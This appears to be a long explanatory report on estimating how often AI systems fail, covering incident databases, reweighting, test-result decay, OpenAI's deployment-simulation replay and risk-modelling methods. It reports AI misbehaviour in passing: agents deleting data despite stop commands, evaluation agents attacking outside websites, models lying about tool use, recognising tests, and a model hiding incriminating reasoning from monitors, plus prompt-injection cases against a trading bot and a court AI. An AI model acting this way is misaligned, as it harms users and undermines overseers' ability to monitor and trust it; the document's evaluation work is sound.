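Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which takes its incident figures mainly from the AI Incident Database, counts 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported a 56% rise the year before. If AI use grew by more than 55% in 2025 and the chance of an incident being reported stayed the same, the average failure rate fell. Nobody has a measure of AI use that covers everything in the database, from robotaxis to voice-cloning scams, so the count alone cannot show whether the failure rate rose or fell. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that the lack of such a measure threatens to undermine new reporting rules in Europe and the United States.

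The yearly totals also keep changing. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI, as Voice&Data reported. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. More than half concern events from before May, and at least 37 concern events in 2025, which would raise that year's total by about a tenth. The database is growing faster, too. It added 101 records from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's roundup for that quarter. By mid-November 2026, the newest record on its front page was number 1828, which is 210 higher than the last record in the May–July batch.

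Atherton, who edits the database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny. The OECD's monitor reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, but the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. A survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a rough check that does not depend on the press. The share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those with incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey also misses most of what the database records, because it does not cover harms to individuals, such as pensioners who lose money to deepfakes.

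A stricter check is possible for self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied statistical models to the AI Incident Database's 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025 to infer which of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", the problem was in. They then did the same with the compulsory reports. The two sets of phases agreed barely more than they would by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement (conference version). The database had no self-driving incidents in 57% of the months, so agreement might be better for a category with more cases. The paper also reports that experts reading the data found turning points that the statistical models did not detect, though experts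 familiar with the industry's history may have recognised events they already knew about.

The mix of incidents has changed along with the total. Before 2023, Booth writes, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in the reports. Since then, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. A language model sorted the incidents into these types, and its developers have not fully validated it. Cybernews sorted the 2025 cases separately and found that 179 of 346 involved deepfakes, 132 fraud (with much overlap) and 37 violent or unsafe content.

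An editor's interests can change the mix too. Of the 148 records from May to July 2026, Atherton places 25 in the group for political influence operations, and 14 of those concern Kosovo. He had noticed manipulated media around an election there and searched back through the local press. A tester who matched a test suite to the proportions in the 148 records would set more than half of the political scenarios in a country of under two million people. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

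### What moves the failure rate

New models change failure rates unevenly. Stanford HAI reports results from KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions that test whether language models can tell knowledge from belief. On questions about a third person's false belief, models released after GPT-4o (May 2024) answered 95% correctly, compared with 79% for older models. When the false belief was the user's own, accuracy rose only from 52.5% to 62.6%. The error rate fell by about three-quarters on one task and by a fifth on a very similar one, so no single correction for model improvement would have worked for both. An update can also make a system worse. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began producing antisemitic text and praise for Hitler soon after xAI relaxed its safety filters.

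New tools and permissions make once-harmless errors more serious. In May 2026, someone used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens, according to the AI Incident Database. The same trick on a chatbot without a wallet would have produced only odd text. That month, Meta's AI support bot also reportedly allowed people to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. A failure rate measured before a system had such powers cannot include failures that depend on them.

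New users create situations that were rare among earlier users. Mengesha and colleagues observe that consumers now use general-purpose chatbots as health tools by default, partly because healthcare organisations have been cautious about adopting AI. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, and found 2 records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Individual cases rose only from 2 to 6, and the other 2025 records are 3 safety tests and 3 composite accounts that summarise many conversations. The composites raise the estimated number of harmful conversations for 2025 to between about 10,000 and 110,000, compared with 2 for 2024. The search confirms that the problem deserves tests, but it doesn't provide a usable rate.

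Attackers adapt to whatever defenders block. Once a developer has fixed an old attack, its success rate will be low, but attackers will have moved on to other methods, so that rate is a poor guide to the current danger. Besides the Morse code, the May 2026 records include hidden instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, apparently meant to manipulate the court's AI system. Attackers also gain from better models. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. Stanford HAI notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings under ordinary use, but that every model tested performed worse under deliberate attack. A model therefore has at least two failure rates, one under ordinary use and one under attack, and its overall rate depends on how many of its users are attackers.

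Better defences lower the failure rate, but often only for the failure that prompted them. xAI responded to the July 2025 episode by removing the posts and temporarily suspending Grok's text replies. In late December, an update let people use Grok to sexualise images of real women and minors, and one estimate put the output at 6,700 sexualised images an hour. xAI then restricted the image tool. A tester who lowered their estimate of Grok's overall failure rate after the July response would have been badly wrong.

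### When old rates can be reweighted

If the failure rate within each use stays the same and only the mix of uses shifts, the tester can correct for the change. The overall rate is the sum, over all uses, of the share of each use multiplied by its failure rate. As an illustration, suppose that a system fails in 0.1% of chat tasks and 2% of agent tasks. With 90% chat and 10% agent work, the total is

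0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

If the mix moves to 50/50, it becomes

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.05%

The total more than triples even though the system has not become worse at anything. Even if a new model halved both rates, the total after the shift would be about 0.53%, above the original 0.29%. A company that followed only the total would conclude that the new model was less safe.

A team needs failure rates for each use to reweight this way. Public incident records can't supply them because they don't show how often each use occurs. A developer can estimate the rates from its own logs, but it has to choose the categories carefully. If "agent work" used to mean short scripts and now includes changes to live databases, the 2% failure rate is an average over a mix of tasks that has changed.

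Reweighting fails if the failure rate within a use changes. If a new model cuts the failure rate for agent tasks from 2% to 0.5% as the mix moves to 50/50, the true total is 0.3%, but a team that reweights the old rates will forecast 1.05%. A developer can measure such errors by forecasting from old conversations and comparing the forecast with later use, as OpenAI has done.

It also fails when a new use appears. If a tenth of all tasks move to a new use and the rest stay evenly divided between chat and agents, the familiar uses contribute 0.945 percentage points to the total. The new use could contribute anywhere from 0 to 10 percentage points, and more data on the familiar uses won't narrow that range.

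Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests using figures from a similar process until real ones are available. His example is a warehouse that replaces its picking system with AI-driven robots. The analyst starts with the known distribution of picking times for ordinary automation, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure, drawn from a distribution in which very large values are relatively common. As the robots produce data, the analyst refits the distribution and tests whether its shape is still right. The approach makes assumptions explicit and easy to revise, but Perrier demonstrates it only in a simulation. An expert also has to guess the initial probability of an extreme failure, which is usually the most important number.

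### How long a clean test result lasts

Old test results go out of date in the same way as old incidents. Suppose a team runs a model *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

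For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model has no failures in n independent runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. This gives 0.3% for 1,000 runs and 15% for 20 runs, close to the exact figure of 14%. The rule assumes independence, and a thousand runs of the same ten scenarios are much weaker evidence than a thousand different scenarios, because a model that handles one run of a scenario well will probably handle the next one well too.

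The bound applies only to the conditions at the time of the test. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers improve so quickly that the failure rate doubles every four months. A bound of 0.3% in January becomes 0.6% in May and 2.4% the following January. A manager who still quotes the original bound after a year is understating the possible rate by a factor of eight.

Spreading the tests over time doesn't avoid the problem. If the team makes its 1,000 clean runs at a steady pace over the year, the earliest runs faced only an eighth of the current failure rate, so each counts as an eighth of a run made today. Weighted this way, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 421 current ones, and the upper bound on today's rate is 0.7%. This correction assumes steady growth. After a sudden change, such as giving an agent access to a payment system, earlier runs may provide no evidence about the new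 danger. Banks have misjudged risk after calm periods in financial markets for a similar reason.

### Discounting old cases by age

A tester can also give old incidents less weight when estimating how common each kind of failure is. The usual method is to choose a half-life, the time after which a case counts half as much as a new one. Discounting reduces the error from out-of-date cases, but it leaves less data. The standard measure of what remains is the effective sample size, which for cases with weights *w* is (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*². If cases arrive at a steady pace, it works out as

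effective sample = 2 × cases per month × half-life in months ÷ ln 2

The AI Incident Database recorded about 30 incidents a month for 2025. With an illustrative half-life of four months, the effective sample is at most 2 × 30 × 4 ÷ 0.693, or about 346, however far back the database goes. The table shows the effect of different half-lives at 30 cases a month, for a kind of failure that makes up 10% of cases. All the half-lives are invented.

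| Half-life | Effective sample | 95% margin of error on the 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 173 | ±4.5 points |
| 4 months | 346 | ±3.2 points |
| 12 months | 1,039 | ±1.8 points |
| No discount, five years of cases | 1,800 | ±1.4 points |

The margins cover only random error, not the effect of an editor's decision to search Kosovo's newspapers. Discounting by age may increase that effect, because it gives the most weight to whatever the editors have just been working on.

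Slow reporting is a further problem with discounting incidents by age. The average reporting delay was 170 days for the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied. If the tester counts age from the event, a case reported that late starts with 38% of full weight under a four-month half-life. A very short half-life would leave the tester relying on the few cases reported quickly, which are probably the most dramatic ones.

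No single half-life is likely to suit every kind of failure. The wording of jailbreaks may change within weeks, while people's willingness to trust a familiar voice on the phone hardly changes. Discounting also treats a rare catastrophe like any other old case. With a four-month half-life, the Replit deletion of July 2025 would have a sixteenth of the weight of a new incident by November 2026. That would be reasonable for estimating how often agents delete databases, but it would be a mistake to remove the scenario from the suite if agents can still delete them.

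### Kinds of failure that recur

The best argument for keeping old cases is that systems keep failing in the same ways even when the frequencies change. Invented legal citations are the clearest example in the May–July 2026 batch. The records include a ruling by an Indian tribunal in August 2024, an American filing produced with ChatGPT in January 2025, false quotations from the legal research product Westlaw CoCounsel in October 2025 and more from Anthropic's Claude Console in May 2026. The models, companies and courts changed over those 21 months, but the same fault appeared in both a general chatbot and software built for lawyers. A test written after the first case would have been relevant to all the later ones.

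The failure behind the Replit deletion has recurred in a different setting. In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, and carried on despite her commands to stop. The data and software were different, but again the agent could destroy something valuable and instructions alone did not prevent it. A tester who had rebuilt the Replit case seven months earlier and varied the type of data would have been well placed to find this failure.

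Similar failures can also recur quickly. Two delivery robots from different companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters within two days in March 2026. In late October, agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The first of three such events took place without Epoch's approval or any warning. Three months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The causes may differ, and Epoch has not verified which models were involved, but in both cases an organisation running an evaluation let its agents act against an outside party.

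These examples show that some old kinds of failure still happen, but they are weaker evidence that most do. Categories as broad as "scams and impersonation" will recur in almost any period, even if the underlying mechanisms change. Catalogues also have no entry for a failure that has stopped happening, so readers see only the ones that persist.

Rebuilding incidents avoids both problems, because the tester tries each failure again even if nobody has reported a repeat. Current models repeated the reported harm in just over half of the replications by Wang and colleagues. Most of those incidents were fairly recent, so the share would probably be lower for incidents from 2020.

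An old incident can remain good evidence that a failure is possible long after it has stopped being useful for estimating how often the failure occurs. It helps less with behaviour that has no precedent, such as the way OpenAI's long-running model persisted in getting round restrictions.

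## Replaying recorded use to forecast how often failures will occur

A developer with its own logs can estimate how often a new model will fail by having it respond in last month's conversations and counting the failures. The developer then doesn't have to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one did, but it still assumes that people will use the system in much the same way. OpenAI calls its version of recorded-use replay deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested it by comparing forecasts with what happened after release.

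### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Cut off a random sample of recent conversations after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live product.
2. Search the replies for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet.
3. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the model that grades the replies, and record how often each failure occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
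4. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

In each case, the new model writes only one reply, continuing a conversation that the old model began. In early trials, replaying several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates. The grader is also a model, GPT-5 Thinking, so an accurate forecast means that two counts by the same grader agree. Both counts will omit any failure the grader cannot detect.

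The team used about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), all from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 failure categories, 11 concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other 9 mostly concern misleading behaviour, such as inventing the results of a web search. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. It excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, the Codex coding agent and all products that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

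The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, and revised them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. By then people had been using GPT-5.4 for weeks, so the revised forecasts were not true pre-release forecasts, but nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April.

### How the forecasts turned out

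The table gives six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 replies. The GPT-5.2 column also serves as a forecast that assumes failure rates will not change.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
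| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses this set in its published safety reports. Nine categories have results from both methods, giving 27 comparisons across the three releases.

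| Change in the actual rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5× | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5× | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The simulation beat Challenging Prompts where it mattered most, by 92% to 54%, but that gap depends heavily on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change for all three releases, and the team counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts scores 7 out of 10. Still, a test that every model passes doesn't help with forecasting, and the simulation detected the changes in extremism.

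The simulation did not forecast failure rates better than assuming they would stay the same. It came closer to the actual GPT-5.4 rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). The score penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count, so common failures affect the average most. Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have scored slightly better than the no-change assumption.

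The simulation and the no-change forecast also perform similarly on other measures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5× over all the forecasts, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the no-change forecast also has a median error of about 1.5×, calculated from the published rates. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but this is mostly because some failures are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

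The simulation was better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Before release, a manager has only the forecasts and can't know which categories will change. The forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by at least 1.5× in eight categories, and the rate then moved in the forecast direction in five of them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and 54% figures, but not the comparison with no change.

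Comparing simulations of both models is a fairer way to read the forecasts. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the actual rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0. Both simulated rates were too low, but they correctly showed an increase because much of the error affects both models. The 92% result is based on comparisons of this kind.

There is suggestive evidence that the simulation forecasts rates better than Challenging Prompts do. It was more accurate in 6 of 9 categories for GPT-5.4. The forecasts registered before release gave a p-value of 0.13, and the revised ones gave 0.006. Williams and colleagues then found a mistake in their calculation of the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it changed the p-value to 0.047. They do not treat this last figure as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

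### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed and actual rates must have come from the simulated surroundings. Those surroundings caused most of the largest errors, including this one. If they had been simulated perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5×. The team had been generating replies through different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

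Failure rates also varied within a single deployment. In the earlier releases, the failure rate for a typical category changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI altered the product's standing instructions during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. A rate for GPT-5.4 measured from 12 to 26 March may not hold in June. The team had sampled from long periods to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent conversations would have been better.

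Calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in these releases. The automated search would have found it in a simulation before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common failure, found in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, the search found no new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations. The team takes this as evidence that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, assuming the search catches every new kind with at least ten examples in the data.

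A test of a related monitor, for OpenAI's internal coding agents, suggests that the assumption is optimistic. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes removing a known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to see whether the monitor would still flag it. Of the cases that the full monitor rated at severity 3 out of 4, the modified monitor gave 95% at least a 2, but fewer than half a 3. Human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or 4, so they would have missed many of these cases.

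OpenAI has kept using the method but has not always checked its forecasts afterwards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation had changed too much since GPT-5.5 for a fair check of that model's forecasts. The changes seem to have improved accuracy, since replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations now gave a median error of 1.2×. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the new flagship, OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that harmful mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. It tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten unchanged categories could appear to change by chance.

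### Why a suite of past failures forecasts badly

Challenging Prompts also come from real conversations, so artificial wording is unlikely to explain their weaker forecasts. But OpenAI chose them because its models had handled them badly. The resulting failure rates are far too high, and the size of the overestimate varies by category. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of the violence prompts and 6.7% of the sexual-content prompts, but in actual use violence failures were only an eighth as common as sexual-content failures.

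Williams and colleagues tried to correct for this by fitting a line, separately for each category, to the logarithms of three earlier models' test scores and actual failure rates. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, and the fitted forecast was 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies, while the actual rate was 11.4.

Choosing prompts by past failure also causes an error that would arise even if every prompt were equally difficult. Suppose a model fails each of 10,000 prompts 1% of the time, at random. In one pass, about 100 prompts fail, and the team saves them as a test suite. If the team reruns the same model on the suite, about one prompt fails. The failure rate on these prompts has dropped from 100% to about 1%, although the model has not changed. This effect is called regression to the mean. A new model that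 failed each prompt 2% of the time would fail about two of the 100, so it would appear to be a great improvement on the original record even though it fails twice as often as the original model.

How much the rate drops depends on how reproducible the failures are. If prompt *i* fails with probability *pᵢ*, the expected failure rate when the same model reruns the saved prompts is approximately

rerun failure rate = Σ*pᵢ*² ÷ Σ*pᵢ*

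If each of 10,000 prompts fails 1% of the time, about 100 fail in one pass and about 1 of those, or 1%, fails again. If instead 100 prompts always fail and the others never do, all 100 fail again and there is no drop. If 50 prompts always fail and the other 9,950 fail 0.5% of the time, about 100 fail in one pass and about half of those fail again.

The argument therefore does not apply to failures that happen nearly every time. It applies only in part to the Replit scenario that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, where current models wiped the records in about half of the runs. A tester can measure how often the old model fails by running it many times on each saved prompt, and should compare the new model with those reruns, not with the original failures.

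Even with reruns, the saved prompts reflect the old model's weak points. If the old model always fails on 100 prompts and the new one always fails on a different 100, the new model will pass the whole suite while failing just as often in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a jailbreak test with prompts that attacking models had generated to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra, which OpenAI notes was to be expected. The fixed test was bound to favour Astra, though Astra may still be more robust, since it also did better against attackers that adapt to its answers.

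A suite of flagged failures can also include the grader's mistakes. On the hate prompts, the grader rated 86.8% of GPT-5.5's answers acceptable, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations.

Williams and colleagues did not measure how much each of these problems contributed to the errors of Challenging Prompts. In their data, the prompts did not always make newer models look better than they were. For GPT-5.1, they predicted that failure rates would rise in eight of the nine categories, but rates rose in only four of those eight.

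### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Replay also gives the model few signs that it is being tested, unlike many invented scenarios. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts of GPT-5.2's work as real use or evaluation. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of those from simulated conversations.

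These figures show that a model can recognise the tests when asked to look, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 noticed during the task. The set also included ordinary tests of ability, such as a mathematics competition, and the detector relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. But GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows a similar gap between tests and real conversations. It explicitly considered that someone might be testing its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be grading or overseeing it, which the paper calls metagaming, in 62% to 76% of samples from those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. The rates in simulated conversations were all within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

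OpenAI adds that many of its own traditional evaluations use real conversations and do not have this problem. Real use can also make a model suspicious. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter cites tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that someone has edited since the model last read it. A simulation with unusually reliable tools could therefore make a model less suspicious than real use would.

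### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside testers cannot replay ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its compilers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models. The resulting forecasts of failure rates had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

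Conversations two to three years old predict failure rates better than one might expect. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also found this in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, which covered five models and 19 categories. Replaying the conversations even reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use, although no model in the original conversations had behaved that way. But 95% of the predictions were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the actual rate, so an estimate of 10 per 100,000 could correspond to anything from about 1 to 110. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but not to tell whether a release has made a failure 50% more frequent.

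Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six categories they associate with agent work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. They also report an average error of only 3.6× across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. The factor of 37 may reflect a few very large errors. It is still plausible that WildChat is a weaker basis for forecasting these categories, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

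Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 3.6× to 4.0×. Errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as expected, since that failure depends on what the model knew. WildChat also lets outsiders compare developers, and Sheahan and Carroll's ranking of models largely agrees with one from the auditing tool Petri. But all the checks against actual failure rates involved OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a poorer guide to other companies' products.

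### Agents, changing surroundings and new tools

An agent's work is harder to replay than a chat because it depends on files, websites and services that may have changed since the original run. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm that testers are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model make up the response to each tool call. They gave that model the original run, a copy of the code as it was then, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

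They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given one real and one simulated run and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tool simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge and simulator may have shared blind spots. Replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones, which is more reassuring, although OpenAI describes the match as only just within the margin of error.

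In September 2026 OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for misbehaviour at severity 3 or above. OpenAI had a model check Astra's written reasoning for misbehaviour, but the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour being harder to detect. OpenAI also cautions that results from its own employees' work do not directly measure safety outside the company.

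More realistic tools would not help with uses missing from the logs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. Single replies to old chat messages would probably not have revealed the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model.

### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its simulation cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would require replaying about 30 million conversations.

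Testers can reduce that number by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then giving each one less weight in the estimate. They can also use a variant of the model that fails more often. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimated how often a small model, Qwen 3 4B, shows rare harmful behaviour by interpolating between it and a less safe variant on which the behaviour is common. This took a thirtieth of the usual number of runs. If the same saving held for a large commercial model, 30 million replays would fall to a million, about the scale of OpenAI's study. But both methods need prompts that give the model an opportunity to cause the harm. If nobody has yet asked an agent to help break into a power company's control systems, the tester has to write that scenario.

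## Building scenarios from a model of the hazard

A tester with no recorded case to copy can build a scenario from a risk model, an explicit account of the steps that lead from a hazard to harm. The procedure has five stages:

1. Name the outcome that would be unacceptable.
2. Trace the paths that could lead to it.
3. Choose a few paths that represent the rest.
4. Find the steps on those paths that the AI system could change.
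5. Write a test for each such step, or for the whole chain.

For the power company, the unacceptable outcome could be an employee using an AI system to cut off a city's electricity. Testers who start from the outcome, as banks do in reverse stress tests, don't have to list every harmful use of AI. They can narrow the search further by considering the decision that the test will inform. Gekker and colleagues imagine a decision maker who cares only about the next year and a single jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the testers can leave out attacks on them.

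Gekker and colleagues find the steps that an AI system could change by looking for capabilities that would remove a bottleneck for the attacker, help with the hardest part of the work, or let the attacker operate on a much larger scale. For the employee, that capability is moving between machines undetected, as described earlier. To test this step, an evaluator could start the AI system on an office computer in a simulated network with ordinary security software, then score whether it reaches the machines that control the substations without raising an alarm. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on what score would be dangerous while the test is being designed, because a dispute is far more harmful once the results are in.

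Small choices in the setup can change which capability a test measures. Gekker and colleagues give the example of testing whether an AI system can discover software flaws. The system may instead recall a flaw from its training data or, if it can search the internet, look it up. Cutting off the internet prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have internet access.

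Even a well-designed test measures only one part of the expected harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model.

### Fault trees, event trees and STPA

Engineers have traced paths to accidents for decades. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Touzet and colleagues list both techniques, along with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), among the methods that AI risk modellers can adapt.

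In a fault tree, the analyst starts with the unwanted outcome and works backwards, joining causes with AND and OR. To cut off the city's power, the employee must reach the control network AND send commands that the equipment accepts AND keep the operators from restoring power quickly. The employee could reach the control network from an office computer OR through a supplier's remote connection OR by plugging in a laptop at a substation. The operators could fail to restore power quickly because they do not notice the attack OR because they are locked out of the equipment. The tree therefore has 3 × 1 × 2 = 6 minimal combinations of causes, and each is a candidate scenario. All six include sending accepted commands, so a safeguard that blocks such commands would stop every attack in the tree.

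A fault tree is good for finding combinations of causes and alternative routes to an outcome. However, it covers only the outcome at the top, so an analyst who asks about power cuts will not learn about stolen customer data. An ordinary fault tree also shows little about the order and timing of events.

In an event tree, the analyst starts with one event and works forwards. Suppose malicious code written by an AI system is running on an office computer. The analyst asks whether the security software raises an alarm, whether the operators disconnect the control network in time, and whether repair crews can restore power by hand. These three yes-or-no questions give up to eight outcomes. In one, the operators disconnect the network in time and the power stays on, but the company can no longer control its substations remotely, which is a new hazard when a storm arrives. An event tree helps the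 analyst find such partial failures and see which defence matters most. This one would not include the supplier's remote connection, because it starts from an office computer.

STPA, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late.

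Suppose the power company also has an AI agent that sorts security alerts and can close false alarms. The employee attacks during scheduled maintenance. The agent closes the alerts because it has been instructed to ignore unusual activity during maintenance, so the operators see nothing wrong. Every part has worked as designed, so an analyst looking for broken parts would probably miss this path. An analyst using STPA would find it by asking when closing an alert is dangerous. The resulting test would give the agent maintenance activity mixed with signs of an intruder.

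STPA does not produce probabilities, so the analyst may end up with a long list of dangerous commands and no way to rank them. The analysis also depends on the diagram, which will omit the supplier's connection if nobody knows it exists.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Classical probabilistic risk assessment assigns a probability to each event in such trees. Jackson and colleagues note that this method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is rarely possible for a language model that people use for almost anything.

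*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and others (2025), tries to solve this problem with a systematic list. As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, the assessor works through an AI system's capabilities, its domain knowledge, its affordances (what it can access and do) and the areas of life it could harm. For each item, the assessor considers how the system could cause harm through competence or incompetence. At the power company, a competent agent could help an intruder, and an incompetent one could damage the control software while repairing it. The assessor then traces paths forwards from the system's features to harm, and backwards from harm to the features that would make it possible.

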